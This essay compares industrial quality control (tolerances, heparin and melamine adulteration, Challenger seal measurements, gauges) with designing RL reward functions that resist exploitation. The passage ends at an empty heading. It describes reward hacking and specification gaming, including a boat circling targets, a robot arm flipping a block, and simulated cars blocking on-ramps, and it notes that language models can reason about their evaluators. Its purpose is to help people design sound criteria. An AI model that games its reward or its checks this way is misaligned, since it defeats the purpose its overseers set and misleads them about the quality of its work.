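# Lessons from industrial quality control for writing success criteria that optimizers cannot easily exploit

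## Suppliers, trained agents and the criteria they are judged by

Quality control is the set of methods manufacturers and their customers use to check that goods meet agreed requirements. Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, often one that controls a robot, by letting it try a task many times and rewarding the tries that score well. Both require someone to write down in advance what counts as success. If those criteria are incomplete, a supplier can be paid in full for a part that meets every written requirement but fails in use, and training can produce a robot that gets the highest possible score without doing its task.

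A robot presses a 30 mm steel shaft into a sealed bore, and the joint must run continuously for 2,000 hours, about twelve weeks, without leaking. This requirement comes from ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2012), an international standard on specifying and measuring machine parts, which uses a shaft running in a sealed hole to illustrate a part's function but doesn't mention a robot. Nobody can wait twelve weeks to check each joint, so a buyer of the joints or an engineer training the robot uses quicker checks, such as the shaft's diameter, the force during pressing or a camera image of the finished joint.

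### How a buyer checks a supplier

Suppose first that a company buys the joints ready-made. It writes a specification, which lists the requirements that the product must meet. Most of these concern a characteristic (a property that someone can measure or check) and set a tolerance (the permitted range for it). A joint that meets the specification is called conforming, but it can still leak.

The supplier and the buyer typically share the work of inspection, as they do under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US rules for federal purchasing. FAR's standard contract clause *Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996) requires the supplier to run its own inspection system, keep records of it, and offer only goods that it has found to conform. The government may also inspect and test the goods, both during and after manufacture. It can reject nonconforming goods or require the supplier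 to correct them at the supplier's expense, and a supplier who offers rejected goods again must disclose the earlier rejection. Acceptance is normally final, except in cases of latent (hidden) defects, fraud, or gross mistakes amounting to fraud. Hidden defects are the worry with the sealed joint, because a seal with a small nick may look perfect on delivery and start leaking at hour 1,500.

Buyers often cannot test every item. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the example of wartime bullets, where testing every one would leave none to ship. A 2,000-hour test of a joint raises a similar problem, since it uses up much of what the buyer is paying for. The usual solution is acceptance sampling, in which the buyer draws a random sample from a batch, called a lot, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the defects in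 the sample.

### How a reward trains an agent

Now suppose the company trains a robot to make the joints itself. The robot's policy is the trained rule by which it chooses its actions. Given the current camera and force sensor readings, the policy determines how likely the robot is to push harder, tilt the shaft or back off. A verifier is any procedure, human, coded or learned, that returns a verdict or score on a result. The reward function is the rule that scores the robot's behaviour during training, often using a verifier's output.

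Training is a loop. The robot presses some shafts, the reward function scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that the actions behind the high scores become more likely. Then the robot presses some more. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define the quantity that the algorithm tries to raise. Written out step by step, it is

$$J = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

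Here r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that the reward function gives for the robot's successive actions. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, the factor in front only rescales the total, and 𝔼 averages over everything that might happen when the robot follows its policy. The joint can affect the total only through the rewards, so if none of them depends on the state of the seal, training gives the robot no incentive to protect it.

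According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), the main sources of reward for language models are a model fitted to people's preferences, the judgments of another AI system, and coded checks such as software tests. Wang and colleagues argue that all of them share a weakness, because they reduce something with many aspects to a single score and so can score very different behaviours the same. A valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score, as may a sound seal and a pinched one if the verifier receives only the force curve.

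### Proxies, reward hacking and optimization pressure

A proxy is something measured in place of what is wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward function a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under a "base policy", some ordinary way of behaving. This fits how people pick proxies. They imagine normal behaviour and choose a number that goes up when things go well.

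Reward hacking, broadly, is scoring well on the criterion without achieving its purpose. Laidlaw and colleagues define it more narrowly, as optimizing a policy for the proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy had. One of their tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars travel among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving the two rewards agree well. The policy trained on average speed made its cars block the on-ramps, so that the highway flowed freely while the cars behind them stood still. Its true reward was about −57,400, compared with −2,300 for the base policy, which imitates human drivers, and −900 for a policy trained directly on commuting time.

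The narrow definition is useful because it is measurable, but it misses some cases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a similar warning sign, the proxy rising while independently assessed performance falls, but notes that an exploit can be present from the start, or can raise the score without changing the real quality. A robot that has pinched the seal since its first day shows no decline. The broad definition includes that robot, so it is better for someone writing a criterion.

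Optimization pressure is how hard and how widely a supplier or a training process searches for whatever scores best. Longer training raises it, and so does choosing the best of fifty trained policies instead of the best of five, so the pressure can rise even when the criterion stays the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists a new model, a larger pool of candidates and a prompt selected against the evaluator among the reasons to recheck whether the score still tracks quality. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues point out in *Specification gaming* (2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way round a slightly wrong specification that a poorer algorithm would never find. Good results with an earlier agent therefore don't show that a criterion is sound.

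### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by the quantity of money, and each tended to choose the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. This account comes from *Goodhart's law* (2018), an anonymous blog post that reproduces what reads as the British economist Charles Goodhart's own recollection. It describes the law as a humorous, throwaway line from a conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists two papers by Goodhart in the volumes from that conference, held in July 1975.

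*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording of the law, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Most people know the later version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

An invented example with the robot shows how a good measure can stop being one. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to press the shaft. In 9,990 of them, the score equals the true quality of the joint, and quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. In the remaining ten, the shaft folds the lip of the seal in a way that happens to give a slightly better force curve than any sound joint. Those ten joints have a quality of 0 and a score of 101.

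Over all 10,000 ways, score and quality have a correlation of 0.994. An engineer who checks 100 presses at random has about a 90% chance of finding no folded seals. Keeping the 5,000 ways with the best scores raises the average quality from 50 to 75, and keeping the best 1,000 raises it to 94. With stricter selection, the average falls to 90 for the best 100 and 50 for the best 20. The ten best-scoring ways are the ten folded seals, with an average quality of 0. The scores stayed the same throughout, but stricter selection increased the share of folded seals, which the score rates wrongly.

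How general is this? El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the measure as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, and ask what happens among the items with the highest M. Everything turns on how often very large errors occur. If the errors follow the bell curve, the correlation among the top items does fade, but extremely slowly. If huge errors are rare but not vanishingly so, trouble can begin once the selected fraction shrinks to about

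$$\alpha = \sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$$

where ρ is the ordinary correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.9 one should not be choosier than the top 49%, and with 0.99 not choosier than the top 14%. Safely picking the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995.

Goodhart's law holds only under certain conditions, so optimizing a proxy can sometimes improve the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that if goal and error both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, harder selection keeps improving the goal, even as the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected items goes to zero. The paper calls this case benign. It also constructs a case where the enormous errors fall mainly on the worst items, and there harder selection drives the goal towards its minimum. The folded seals resemble this second case.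 For the robot, ordinary sensor noise is therefore a smaller worry than a rare way of pressing that fools the sensor completely.

The same failure can occur without any measurement error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent with limited resources whose reward covers only some of the things its user cares about. It gives the conditions under which optimizing that reward without limit drives the user's overall benefit arbitrarily low. Similarly, if a specification covers the shaft but not the seal, a supplier can fund a better shaft by spending less on the seal.

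### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

Economists encountered incomplete criteria in contracts long before designers of reward functions did. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that these designers are in much the same position as economists, who study how to write good incomplete contracts because covering every eventuality is routinely impossible. The similarity is a fair reason to look at what buyers have learned, although a robot is not a supplier.

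| | Supplier | Agent in training |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Profit, occasionally deceit | None needed |
| Number of attempts | Few, since each lot costs material and labour | Up to millions in simulation, each nearly free |
| Knowledge of the test | Reads the specification, may know the sampling plan | May never see the test, but learns from each score |
| Cost of being caught | Rework, lost payment, a lost contract | A lower score |
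| Judging or shaping | Judges finished goods, shapes later ones through money | Each score directly changes the policy |

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that the gap between score and quality widens with pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. The folded seals support this, since picking the top ten scores requires no intent to deceive. The row on intent may be less clear-cut for large language models, which Wang and colleagues describe as able to reason about how others evaluate them.

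Retries matter for both suppliers and trained agents. The federal clause requires a supplier to disclose an earlier rejection. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, similarly recommends reporting a robot's success separately for first attempts, retries the robot makes by itself, and attempts with human help. Retries also reveal information about the test. A policy that gets a score after each of a million attempts can become fitted to the verifier's quirks without any access to its code, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording whether an agent is given the verdict when it retries.

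The difference in the last row is probably the most fundamental, though it is one of degree. Inspection has always influenced production a little. Harold Dodge, one of the founders of acceptance sampling, wrote in 1942 that the system should encourage producers to control their own processes, with less inspection as the quality it found improved. But that influence depends on a manager, who looks at the costs and decides whether to repair a machine or cheat. A reward changes the policy without any such decision, so any error in the reward affects the policy directly. A verifier that only checks a finished policy before deployment is closer to an ordinary inspector, unless an engineer runs it on twenty policies and keeps the one with the best score.

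The comparison is therefore an analogy, and each step of it needs testing. Rules that rest on arithmetic, such as the odds that a random sample misses a rare defect, should hold whoever or whatever made the joints. Rules that work because a supplier fears losing the contract don't transfer to a policy, which has no such fear. Many of the other rules may or may not transfer, and only measurements on robots and software agents can settle which ones do.

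## Turning a purpose into something that can be measured

The purpose of the joint is for the shaft to run for 2,000 hours without leaking. No instrument can measure that on a finished joint, so someone has to replace it with requirements on properties that instruments can measure, and part of the purpose may be lost in the process. The standard behind the shaft example, ISO 17450-2, separates the steps of this replacement and names what can go wrong at each one. It deals with machine parts, so applying it to a robot's reward is an analogy.

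### From purpose to requirement to measurement

ISO calls an ordered set of operations an operator. A functional operator correlates perfectly with the part's purpose, which for the shaft means those 2,000 leak-free hours. Usually nobody can write one out as a series of well-defined steps, so ISO treats it as an ideal used only for comparison. Engineers compare requirements and measurements with it to judge how well each one expresses the purpose.

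The specification operator is the written requirement with every step spelled out. For example, a drawing might specify a shaft of "30 h7", a standard code that allows diameters from 29.979 to 30.000 mm. A real shaft is slightly uneven and so has many diameters, and the code stands for a procedure that picks out particular ones. First, an ideal cylinder is fitted to the real surface by least squares. Straight lines are then drawn through the cylinder's axis at right angles to it. Each line meets the surface at two points, and the distance between them is one diameter. All of these diameters must be within the limits. Other procedures, such as finding the narrowest cylinder that the shaft would fit inside, can give a different diameter for the same shaft.

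The verification operator is the measurement that someone actually carries out. For example, an inspector might close a micrometer, a hand-held gauge with two flat jaws, on the shaft in a few places.

For the robot, the purpose stays the same. The written requirement might be that the shaft sits 25 mm deep in the bore and that the pressing force never exceeds 400 newtons. The measurement is whatever the reward code computes from the sensor readings. A reward designer can easily skip the written requirement and go straight from the purpose to the code. Then, if a leaking joint gets a high score, nobody can tell whether the requirement was wrong or the code failed to check it.

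### Four gaps

The gap between the purpose and the requirement is called "ambiguity of the description of the function". The Czech edition of the standard, Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh's *ČSN EN ISO 17450-2* (2022), gives the example of a drawing that specifies a shaft's diameter and surface roughness. The gap depends on how well those requirements ensure that a shaft that meets them will run for 2,000 hours without leaking, and that a shaft that doesn't meet them won't.

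The second condition is easy to forget. A shaft of 29.975 mm fails the drawing but might run well, in which case the buyer has thrown away a good part. In training, a criterion that gives a low score to a sound way of pressing steers the policy away from it. The standard adds that one function usually has to be represented by several requirements, such as the size, form and texture of the same surface. In its example, both requirements concern the shaft, and neither covers the seal.

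ISO called this gap "correlation uncertainty" in the 2002 version of the standard. That name is closer than the newer one to how Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy.

"Ambiguity of specification" arises when a requirement leaves out an instruction, so people can interpret it in more than one way. ISO's example is the height of a step on a part, given as 30 ± 0.1 mm without saying how to fit ideal surfaces to its real, uneven faces. Two inspectors can both follow the drawing and get different heights, and a supplier has an incentive to prefer the interpretation that passes more parts.

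"Method uncertainty" arises when the measurement does something other than what the requirement prescribes. Suppose a drawing requires a shaft to fit inside a cylinder 30.1 mm in diameter, but the inspector measures the shaft's diameter with a micrometer instead. A shaft that measures 30.08 mm across at every point but is bowed by 0.05 mm along its length will pass. It should fail, because the narrowest cylinder that encloses it is about 30.13 mm wide. A better micrometer wouldn't help, since according to the Czech edition, even perfect equipment cannot bring the measurement uncertainty below the method uncertainty.

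The remaining uncertainty is "implementation uncertainty", which comes from the instrument and its surroundings. The same edition mentions imperfections in the micrometer's spindle and jaws, and environmental effects. Calibration estimates how much of the uncertainty comes from the instrument.

All four gaps have counterparts in the robot's reward:

| Gap | Example in the robot's reward | What narrows it |
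|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity of the description of the function | The reward covers depth and force, but nothing covers the lip of the seal | A further requirement |
| Ambiguity of specification | "25 mm deep" doesn't say whether the depth counts during the press or after the robot lets go | A fuller definition |
| Method uncertainty | The code reads the gripper's position and assumes that the shaft moved with it | A measurement closer to the requirement |
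| Implementation uncertainty | The force sensor drifts as it warms up | Calibration or a better sensor |

A better sensor reduces only implementation uncertainty. If a robot gets high scores for bad joints because the reward doesn't account for the seal, replacing the camera won't fix the problem.

One limit of the analogy is that ISO treats the gaps as uncertainties that an engineer can ideally quantify. This works for an honest machinist, whose shafts vary within a gap more or less by chance. Under optimization pressure, as with the folded seals, the worst case within a gap matters more than its typical size.

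### Heparin

Two scandals of 2008 show how a cheap substitute can meet a requirement without serving its purpose. One involved heparin, a blood thinner that manufacturers extract mainly from pig intestines. The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), a nongovernmental body, publishes the tests that such drugs must pass. *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, explains that US law treats a product that fails these tests as adulterated.

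The old heparin potency test measured how much a sample delayed clotting compared with a known control. According to *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues, 2019), the test relied on the assumption that a contaminated sample would be weaker than pure heparin and would therefore fail.

Then someone began diluting heparin with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), a related substance with chemically added sulfate groups. OSCS also slows clotting. Szajek, Chess and colleagues (2016) report in *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* that it could meet the USP tests of the time, including the clotting test.

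The motive was probably money. According to a Pew Charitable Trusts fact sheet, OSCS cost nearly 100 times less to produce than heparin. Disease had shrunk China's pig herds, and the price of heparin more than doubled between May and November 2007. One industry insider put the profit from the fake at $1 million to $3 million. *Analytics behind the times* (BioCentury, 2009) says whoever did it knew OSCS would pass. That is plausible, but investigators never found the culprit.

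The death toll is uncertain. Devlin and colleagues put it at more than 100 in North America. FDA's *Information on Adverse Event Reports and Heparin*, a tally by the US drug regulator, lists 149 reports of deaths with allergic symptoms or low blood pressure between January 2007 and May 2008. Of these, 105 fall in the five months from November 2007, compared with three in all of 2006. But the FDA received 146 of the 149 reports after the start of 2008, including most of those about deaths in early 2007, so publicity probably prompted some of them. According to GAO, the FDA could not determine whether contaminated heparin had caused any of the deaths, though the jump in reported deaths is hard to explain without the contamination.

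The clotting test closely matched heparin's purpose, which is to prevent clots. But it didn't check whether the drug caused a dangerous reaction. Real heparin had a long record of safe use, so a test for that must have seemed unnecessary. A substitute that meets every written requirement may still fail the many unwritten ones that the genuine product meets.

The USP revised its standard in three stages. It first added two tests of identity, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) and a method that separates molecules in an electric field. It later replaced the clotting test, swapped the electric-field method for a form of chromatography that laboratories found easier to run, and added limits on the length of heparin's chain-like molecules. Szajek and colleagues describe the resulting four tests as "orthogonal", meaning that they probe different properties:

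| Test | What it measures | What it requires or detects |
|---|---|---|
| NMR | Structure of the sugar units and the links between them | Detects OSCS down to 0.25% by weight |
| Chromatography | Density of electric charge | Detects OSCS down to 0.1% |
| Molecular weight | Length of the chains | Average of 15,000 to 19,000 daltons, with limits on the spread |
| Factor Xa and factor IIa activity | Inhibition of two clotting enzymes through antithrombin, a protein in the blood | The two activities must stand in a ratio of 0.9 to 1.1 |

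The test in the last row replaced the clotting test. Any substance that slowed clotting, by any mechanism, could pass the old test. The new one uses purified ingredients to measure the mechanism through which heparin acts, so OSCS can't contribute to the reading. Devlin and colleagues explain that one of the limits on chain length is there to keep manufacturers from blending failed lots into good ones.

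The recalls deserve much of the credit that Szajek and colleagues give the new tests for ending the spike in adverse events. The recalls began in January 2008, and the FDA's count of deaths with the telltale symptoms had already fallen from 29 in February to 10 in March, when the first screening tests became public.

### Melamine

The milk scandal of the same year involved a much cruder fake. Buyers pay for the protein in milk, but laboratories usually measure nitrogen. In the standard Kjeldahl method, a chemist breaks the sample down in hot acid, measures all the nitrogen that it contained, and multiplies by a conversion factor. For milk the factor is 6.38, because about 15.7% of milk protein is nitrogen:

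$$\text{protein reading} = 6.38 \times \text{nitrogen}$$

*Voltamperometric Discrimination of Urea and Melamine Adulterated Skimmed Milk Powder* points out that this method cannot distinguish the nitrogen in protein from nitrogen in anything else. The proxy was therefore never exact. Milk naturally contains 180 to 400 parts per million of urea, which is 47% nitrogen, so the method overstates the protein in each kilogram of unadulterated milk by roughly half a gram to a gram. That error is too small to matter in a product with about 30 grams of protein per kilogram.

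Melamine, an industrial chemical used in laminates and plastics, is two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so one gram adds 0.667 × 6.38 ≈ 4.25 grams to the protein reading. Suppose a dealer has 1,000 litres of milk with 30 grams of protein per litre and adds 100 litres of water. The mixture still contains 30 kg of protein but needs 33 kg to give the old reading. The missing 3 kg corresponds to 470 grams of nitrogen, or about 700 grams of melamine. After adding it, the dealer can sell 1,100 litres that test as full-strength milk.

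Companies received complaints about sick babies as early as December 2007, and the first child died on 1 May 2008, according to *The Melamine Incident*, an account by Gossner and colleagues. The story did not reach the press until September, when 14 infants who had drunk the same brand of formula had kidney stones. Investigators then found melamine in the products of 22 manufacturers. The most contaminated powder from the Sanlu Group, the company at the centre of the scandal, contained 2,563 mg per kilogram, enough to raise its protein reading by 1.1 percentage points. *Long-term follow-up of nephrotoxicity in rats administered both melamine and cyanuric acid* cites a 2008 World Health Organization report that 294,000 infants were affected. It also notes that the trick was already known from an earlier outbreak, in which melamine in US pet food made cats and dogs ill.

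The authorities responded by testing for melamine itself. China set provisional limits of 1 mg per kilogram for infant formula and 2.5 mg for other foods, and Europe, the United States and Canada adopted them, according to *Occurrence of 5-Hydroxymethylfurfural, Acrylamide, 3-Monochloro-1,2-Propanoldiol and Melamine in Infant Formulas*. The limits aren't zero because melamine is so widely used that traces in food are inevitable (Tillett 2009, *Chronicle of a Health Crisis*). At 1 mg per kilogram, melamine raises the apparent protein content by only about 4 mg, too little to make adulteration worthwhile.

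This repair is narrower than the one for heparin. The nitrogen test remained in normal use, and a second test was added to detect one known fake, but other nitrogen-rich chemicals can still raise the reading. A more general remedy is to precipitate the protein with acid and measure the nitrogen only in what settles out, since small molecules such as urea mostly stay dissolved.

### The boat and the block

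Trained agents have found substitutes of the same kind without anyone intending to cheat. Krakovna and colleagues retell two cases from 2016 and 2017 in their article on specification gaming, both involving agents far less capable than present ones.

In the first case, an agent played a boat-racing game. The designers wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. In an ordinary race, finishing and hitting targets are correlated, as protein and nitrogen are in unadulterated milk. The agent learned to drive in circles and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared.

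Researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block. That face is one block's height above the table when the red block sits on the blue one, but also when the red block lies upside down on the table. Flipping the block is easier than stacking it, so the robot flipped it.

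The game counted the targets correctly, and the simulator had the exact height of the block, so neither failure came from measurement error. The failures are direct evidence that the gap between purpose and requirement matters in AI systems as well as in drugs and milk, but they don't show which remedy works.

### Asking what else would give the same reading

Asking what else would produce the same reading would have exposed all four weaknesses. To answer that question, the writer of a criterion has to describe each measurement literally. The milk test measured nitrogen, and a chemist who describes it that way can list a dozen cheap sources of nitrogen in a minute, but someone who calls the same number "protein content" may never think to look for them.

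Suppose the main check on the robot's work is the force curve. The force rises when the shaft meets the seal, stays fairly level during the slide, and jumps when the shaft hits the shoulder at the bottom of the bore. A folded seal lip might produce the same curve. So might a metal chip on the shoulder, which stops the shaft a little early, or a tilted shaft that jams against the wall.

The next step is to find, for each impostor, a test that depends on a different physical principle. A leak test pumps air into the joint and watches the pressure, so it responds to gas flow and can reveal a folded lip even when the force curve is perfect. A depth gauge would find the chip. A second force sensor would add little. It reduces implementation uncertainty by protecting against a broken sensor, but a folded lip that produces a normal reading on one force sensor will do so on both. Devlin and colleagues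 similarly note that unusual stretches of the heparin molecule that resist digestion by enzymes can escape a separation test and still show up in NMR.

It also helps if a test can recognize the genuine product, whatever the fake is made of. In the USP's NMR test, the operator looks for five groups of signals that heparin must produce, then examines regions of the spectrum where pure heparin produces none. A signal there points to an impurity, even one nobody has seen before. One alternative that Devlin and colleagues review treats the sample with nitrous acid before separating it on a gel. It is cheap and detects OSCS at 0.1%, but it works only if the contaminant lacks a particular sulfate group, so the tester has to know roughly what to look for. For the robot, measuring how closely a joint resembles joints that have run for 2,000 hours is likewise safer than training a detector for folded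 lips alone.

Adding tests has drawbacks. Szajek and colleagues report that the USP's experts simplified an NMR analysis because of worries that inexperienced technicians at heparin factories would misread the full version. The experts checked the simpler version on 31 samples. The USP also had to keep heparin available while tightening the standard. Each new test also rejects some good items, which matters for the easily forgotten half of ISO's definition.

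Experience with real adulterants supports using tests based on independent principles for drugs. The case for using them with robots rests on analogy, although the reasoning about shared blind spots applies no matter who or what made the joint.

### Does another test just move the search?

A sceptic might object that each new test closes one route and the supplier then looks for another. The heparin case partly supports this. Devlin and colleagues warn that screening methods aimed at OSCS may leave the drug poorly protected against other contaminants. In the same year, Mendes, Meneghetti and colleagues (2019) reported a variety of oversulfated contaminants in crude heparin in *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants*. Milk also remains vulnerable to fraud. *Occurrence of Melamine and Cyanuric Acid in Milk*, a 2025 study of products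 on sale in Croatia, describes milk powder as one of the most commonly adulterated foods, second only to olive oil.

A test can be worth having even if someone could beat it, as long as beating it costs enough. Suppose a fake costs 1% as much as heparin. A supplier who replaces a fifth of the heparin with it saves 19.8% on material. If a test detects the fake at 0.1%, the supplier must stay below that level and saves less than 0.1%, which is hardly worth the trouble. The supplier could instead develop a new fake that matches heparin's structure, charge, chain length and action on two enzymes, but it would be very close to heparin and might well cost more.

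This works on suppliers because they compare costs. Another attempt by a robot in simulation costs almost nothing, so what matters is whether training still finds an exploit, and how often. In an invented example, a robot can press the shaft in 10,000 ways, and the ten best-scoring ways all fold the seal. A leak test then catches nine of those ten and passes every sound joint. Nine of the ten best-scoring ways that remain are sound, and the average quality of the top ten rises from 0 to about 90. But the remaining fold still has the best score, and an algorithm that searches thoroughly enough will settle on it.

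If two tests each miss one bad joint in a hundred, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in ten thousand of the bad joints that a production line makes by chance. This rate doesn't apply when a training algorithm selects joints for passing both tests, because the selection favours the rare bad joints that pass. An engineer who adds a ten-second leak test to the reward should therefore expect training to favour any joint that holds air for ten seconds, and should cut open some of the best-scoring ones.

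## Finding what a tolerance leaves uncontrolled

A tolerance on a shaft's diameter limits only the diameter. The supplier can choose any shape, straightness and finish that keeps the diameter in range, and will tend to choose the cheapest. In the heparin and milk cases, someone substituted another substance, but a specification can fall just as far short of its purpose when the material is right and the measurement is exact.

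### A shaft with equal diameters that isn't round

Take a drawing that asks for a shaft of 30.00 ± 0.05 mm, and a shaft whose cross-section has three slight bulges, or lobes. Its radius in millimetres at angle θ is

$$r(\theta) = 15 + 0.05\cos 3\theta$$

A diameter is the sum of two opposite radii. Directly opposite each bulge is a hollow of the same size, so the two cancel:

$$r(\theta) + r(\theta + \pi) = 30 + 0.05\cos 3\theta - 0.05\cos 3\theta = 30.00$$

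Every diameter is exactly in the middle of the tolerance. But the tips of the lobes are 15.05 mm from the centre, so the shaft needs a round bore of at least 30.10 mm. A bore of 30.06 mm, which seems to leave room to spare, is too small.

The usual tools don't detect the problem. A micrometer's flat jaws touch the shaft at slightly different points from the ones in the formula, but the reading changes by less than 0.002 mm. A tape wrapped around the shaft also gives 30.00 mm. The British 50p coin deliberately uses this kind of shape, with seven sides but the same width in every direction, so that a coin machine can recognize it whichever way it lands.

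In the sealed joint, the seal's lip would have to follow the surface in and out by 0.10 mm three times per turn. At 1,500 turns a minute, it would do so 540 million times in 2,000 hours.

Measuring more diameters doesn't help. Any outline of this kind is a circle of radius R plus waves, where wave n has n bulges around the circumference, a height aₙ and a starting angle φₙ. Adding opposite radii gives

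$$r(\theta) + r(\theta+\pi) = 2R + 2\sum_{n\ \text{even}} a_n \cos(n\theta + \varphi_n)$$

Measuring a shaft's diameter in a few directions will reveal an oval, which has two lobes, but it will never reveal an odd number of equal lobes, such as three, five or seven. This is a practical problem for machinists because centreless grinding, a common way of finishing shafts, is known for leaving odd numbers of lobes.

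### The Challenger's boosters

A similar weakness came up in the inquiry into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Its booster rockets were stacks of steel segments about 3.7 m across, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints between them. Shipping and reuse pushed the segments slightly out of round. To check the fit, workers measured the diameters of the two mating ends at six positions, 30 degrees apart. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident wrote, "What really counts, of course, are differences of radii". Diameters alone don't determine those, it explained, because nobody knows during assembly how far off the centres are. In the formula above, an off-centre circle is the wave with n = 1, which also vanishes from the diameters.

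The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, often gets credit for the further point that a shape can have the same diameter in every direction without being a circle. *Did Feynman cite a fallacy about only circles having the same width* (2019), a reposted question-and-answer thread, paraphrases the remark from his memoir. Feynman (1988), in *An Outsider's Inside View of the Challenger Inquiry*, describes workers using a hydraulic press to make the segments round again but doesn't mention diameters, so the Commission's own sentence is firmer evidence.

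Poor roundness may also have contributed to the accident, but this is much less certain. During assembly, the two ends of the joint that later failed overlapped most at about 300 degrees around the circumference, and the flame emerged at about 305 degrees. But the segments slowly change shape as the propellant relaxes, and the Commission could not tell whether the overlap had lasted the seven weeks until launch. Its tests also showed that cold made the O-rings spring back much more slowly.

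### Limits on shape, and what they are measured from

The most direct remedy is a form tolerance, which limits shape separately from size. A roundness tolerance of 0.01 mm requires each cross-section to fit between two circles with the same centre whose radii differ by 0.01 mm. The lobed shaft needs circles with radii of 14.95 and 15.05 mm, a difference of ten times the tolerance, so it fails. A roundness tolerance doesn't control straightness or size, so a shaft can be round at every point along its length and still be bowed or 2 mm too thin.

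On a drawing that follows ISO rules, a size tolerance such as 30.00 ± 0.05 mm applies by default to diameters measured between two opposite points. Adding an E in a circle invokes the envelope requirement, which also limits the shaft's shape. The whole shaft must then fit inside a perfect cylinder 30.05 mm in diameter, while each measured diameter must still be at least 29.95 mm. This rules out any lobe, bow or bump that would keep the shaft out of a 30.05 mm bore.

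Without such a symbol, each requirement applies independently. This rule is in ISO 8015, whose 1985 first edition set out how limits on size relate to limits on shape, according to ISO's summary. The main American standard, ASME Y14.5, has the opposite default, so a plain size tolerance normally includes the envelope. The lobed shaft can therefore meet "30.00 ± 0.05" on an ISO drawing but fail it on an ASME one. A reward function works like the ISO drawing. An experienced fitter would assume that a shaft at the right depth should also be straight and undamaged, but training doesn't add those requirements unless someone writes them into the reward.

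Positions also need a datum, a reference surface or axis from which to measure them. "25 mm deep" could mean 25 mm below the machined face of the housing, or the robot could calculate the depth from a height above the table. The two agree only while the housing sits properly in its fixture. If a metal chip lifts the housing by 1 mm, a shaft whose top is at the right height above the table is 1 mm too deep in the bore. The choice of datum matters more when a robot is being trained, because it may be able to move the housing too. If the reward uses height above the table, the robot can improve its score by tipping or lifting the housing without improving the joint. Using a datum on the housing itself prevents this.

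### One gauge for everything that must fit together

A shaft can meet each of several separate limits and still not fit. Suppose the bore is 30.07 mm wide and the drawing allows a diameter of up to 30.05 mm and a bow of up to 0.04 mm, checked separately. A straight 30.05 mm shaft fits, and so does a 30.00 mm shaft with a 0.04 mm bow, which needs 30.04 mm of space. A 30.05 mm shaft with the same bow passes both checks but needs 30.09 mm, which is 0.02 mm more than the bore provides.

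Lowering the limit on diameter to 30.03 mm would solve this, but it would also reject straight shafts of 30.04 mm that would have fitted. It is better to test diameter and bow together. A ring as long as the bore, with a straight hole of 30.07 mm, accepts exactly the shafts that would fit, without anyone measuring bow or diameter.

Taylor's principle, named after the British engineer William Taylor, requires two kinds of gauge. The "go" gauge should have the full form of the mating part and check everything that affects the fit at once. The "no-go" gauge should check the opposite limit, one feature at a time. For a shaft with a specified diameter of 30.00 ± 0.05 mm, the go gauge is a full-length ring of 30.05 mm that must slide over the shaft. The no-go gauge is a 29.95 mm gap between two flat jaws that must not slip over the shaft anywhere.

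The lobed shaft shows why the go gauge needs to be a full ring. A 30.05 mm gap gauge slips over the shaft in every direction, but a 30.05 mm ring won't go on. The no-go gauge needs to be a gap instead, because a ring can miss a thin spot. An oval shaft might measure 30.04 mm one way and 29.90 mm the other, which is too thin. A 29.95 mm no-go ring catches on the wide direction, so the shaft seems thick enough, but a gap gauge of the same size slips over the narrow direction and reveals the fault. The two gauges need different shapes because a fit requires every condition to hold at once, whereas a single thin spot makes a shaft too thin.

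The same reasoning applies to a robot's reward. A slight tilt may be harmless during a gentle press, and a hard press may be harmless if the shaft is straight, but a hard press on a tilted shaft can cut the seal. In a machine shop, errors seldom all reach their limits on the same part, whereas rewarding a policy for speed pushes it to work at several limits at once. An engineer should therefore test those limits in combination. This advice rests on arithmetic and analogy, since nobody has measured the effect on a robot pressing shafts.

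### The end of an attempt and the way there

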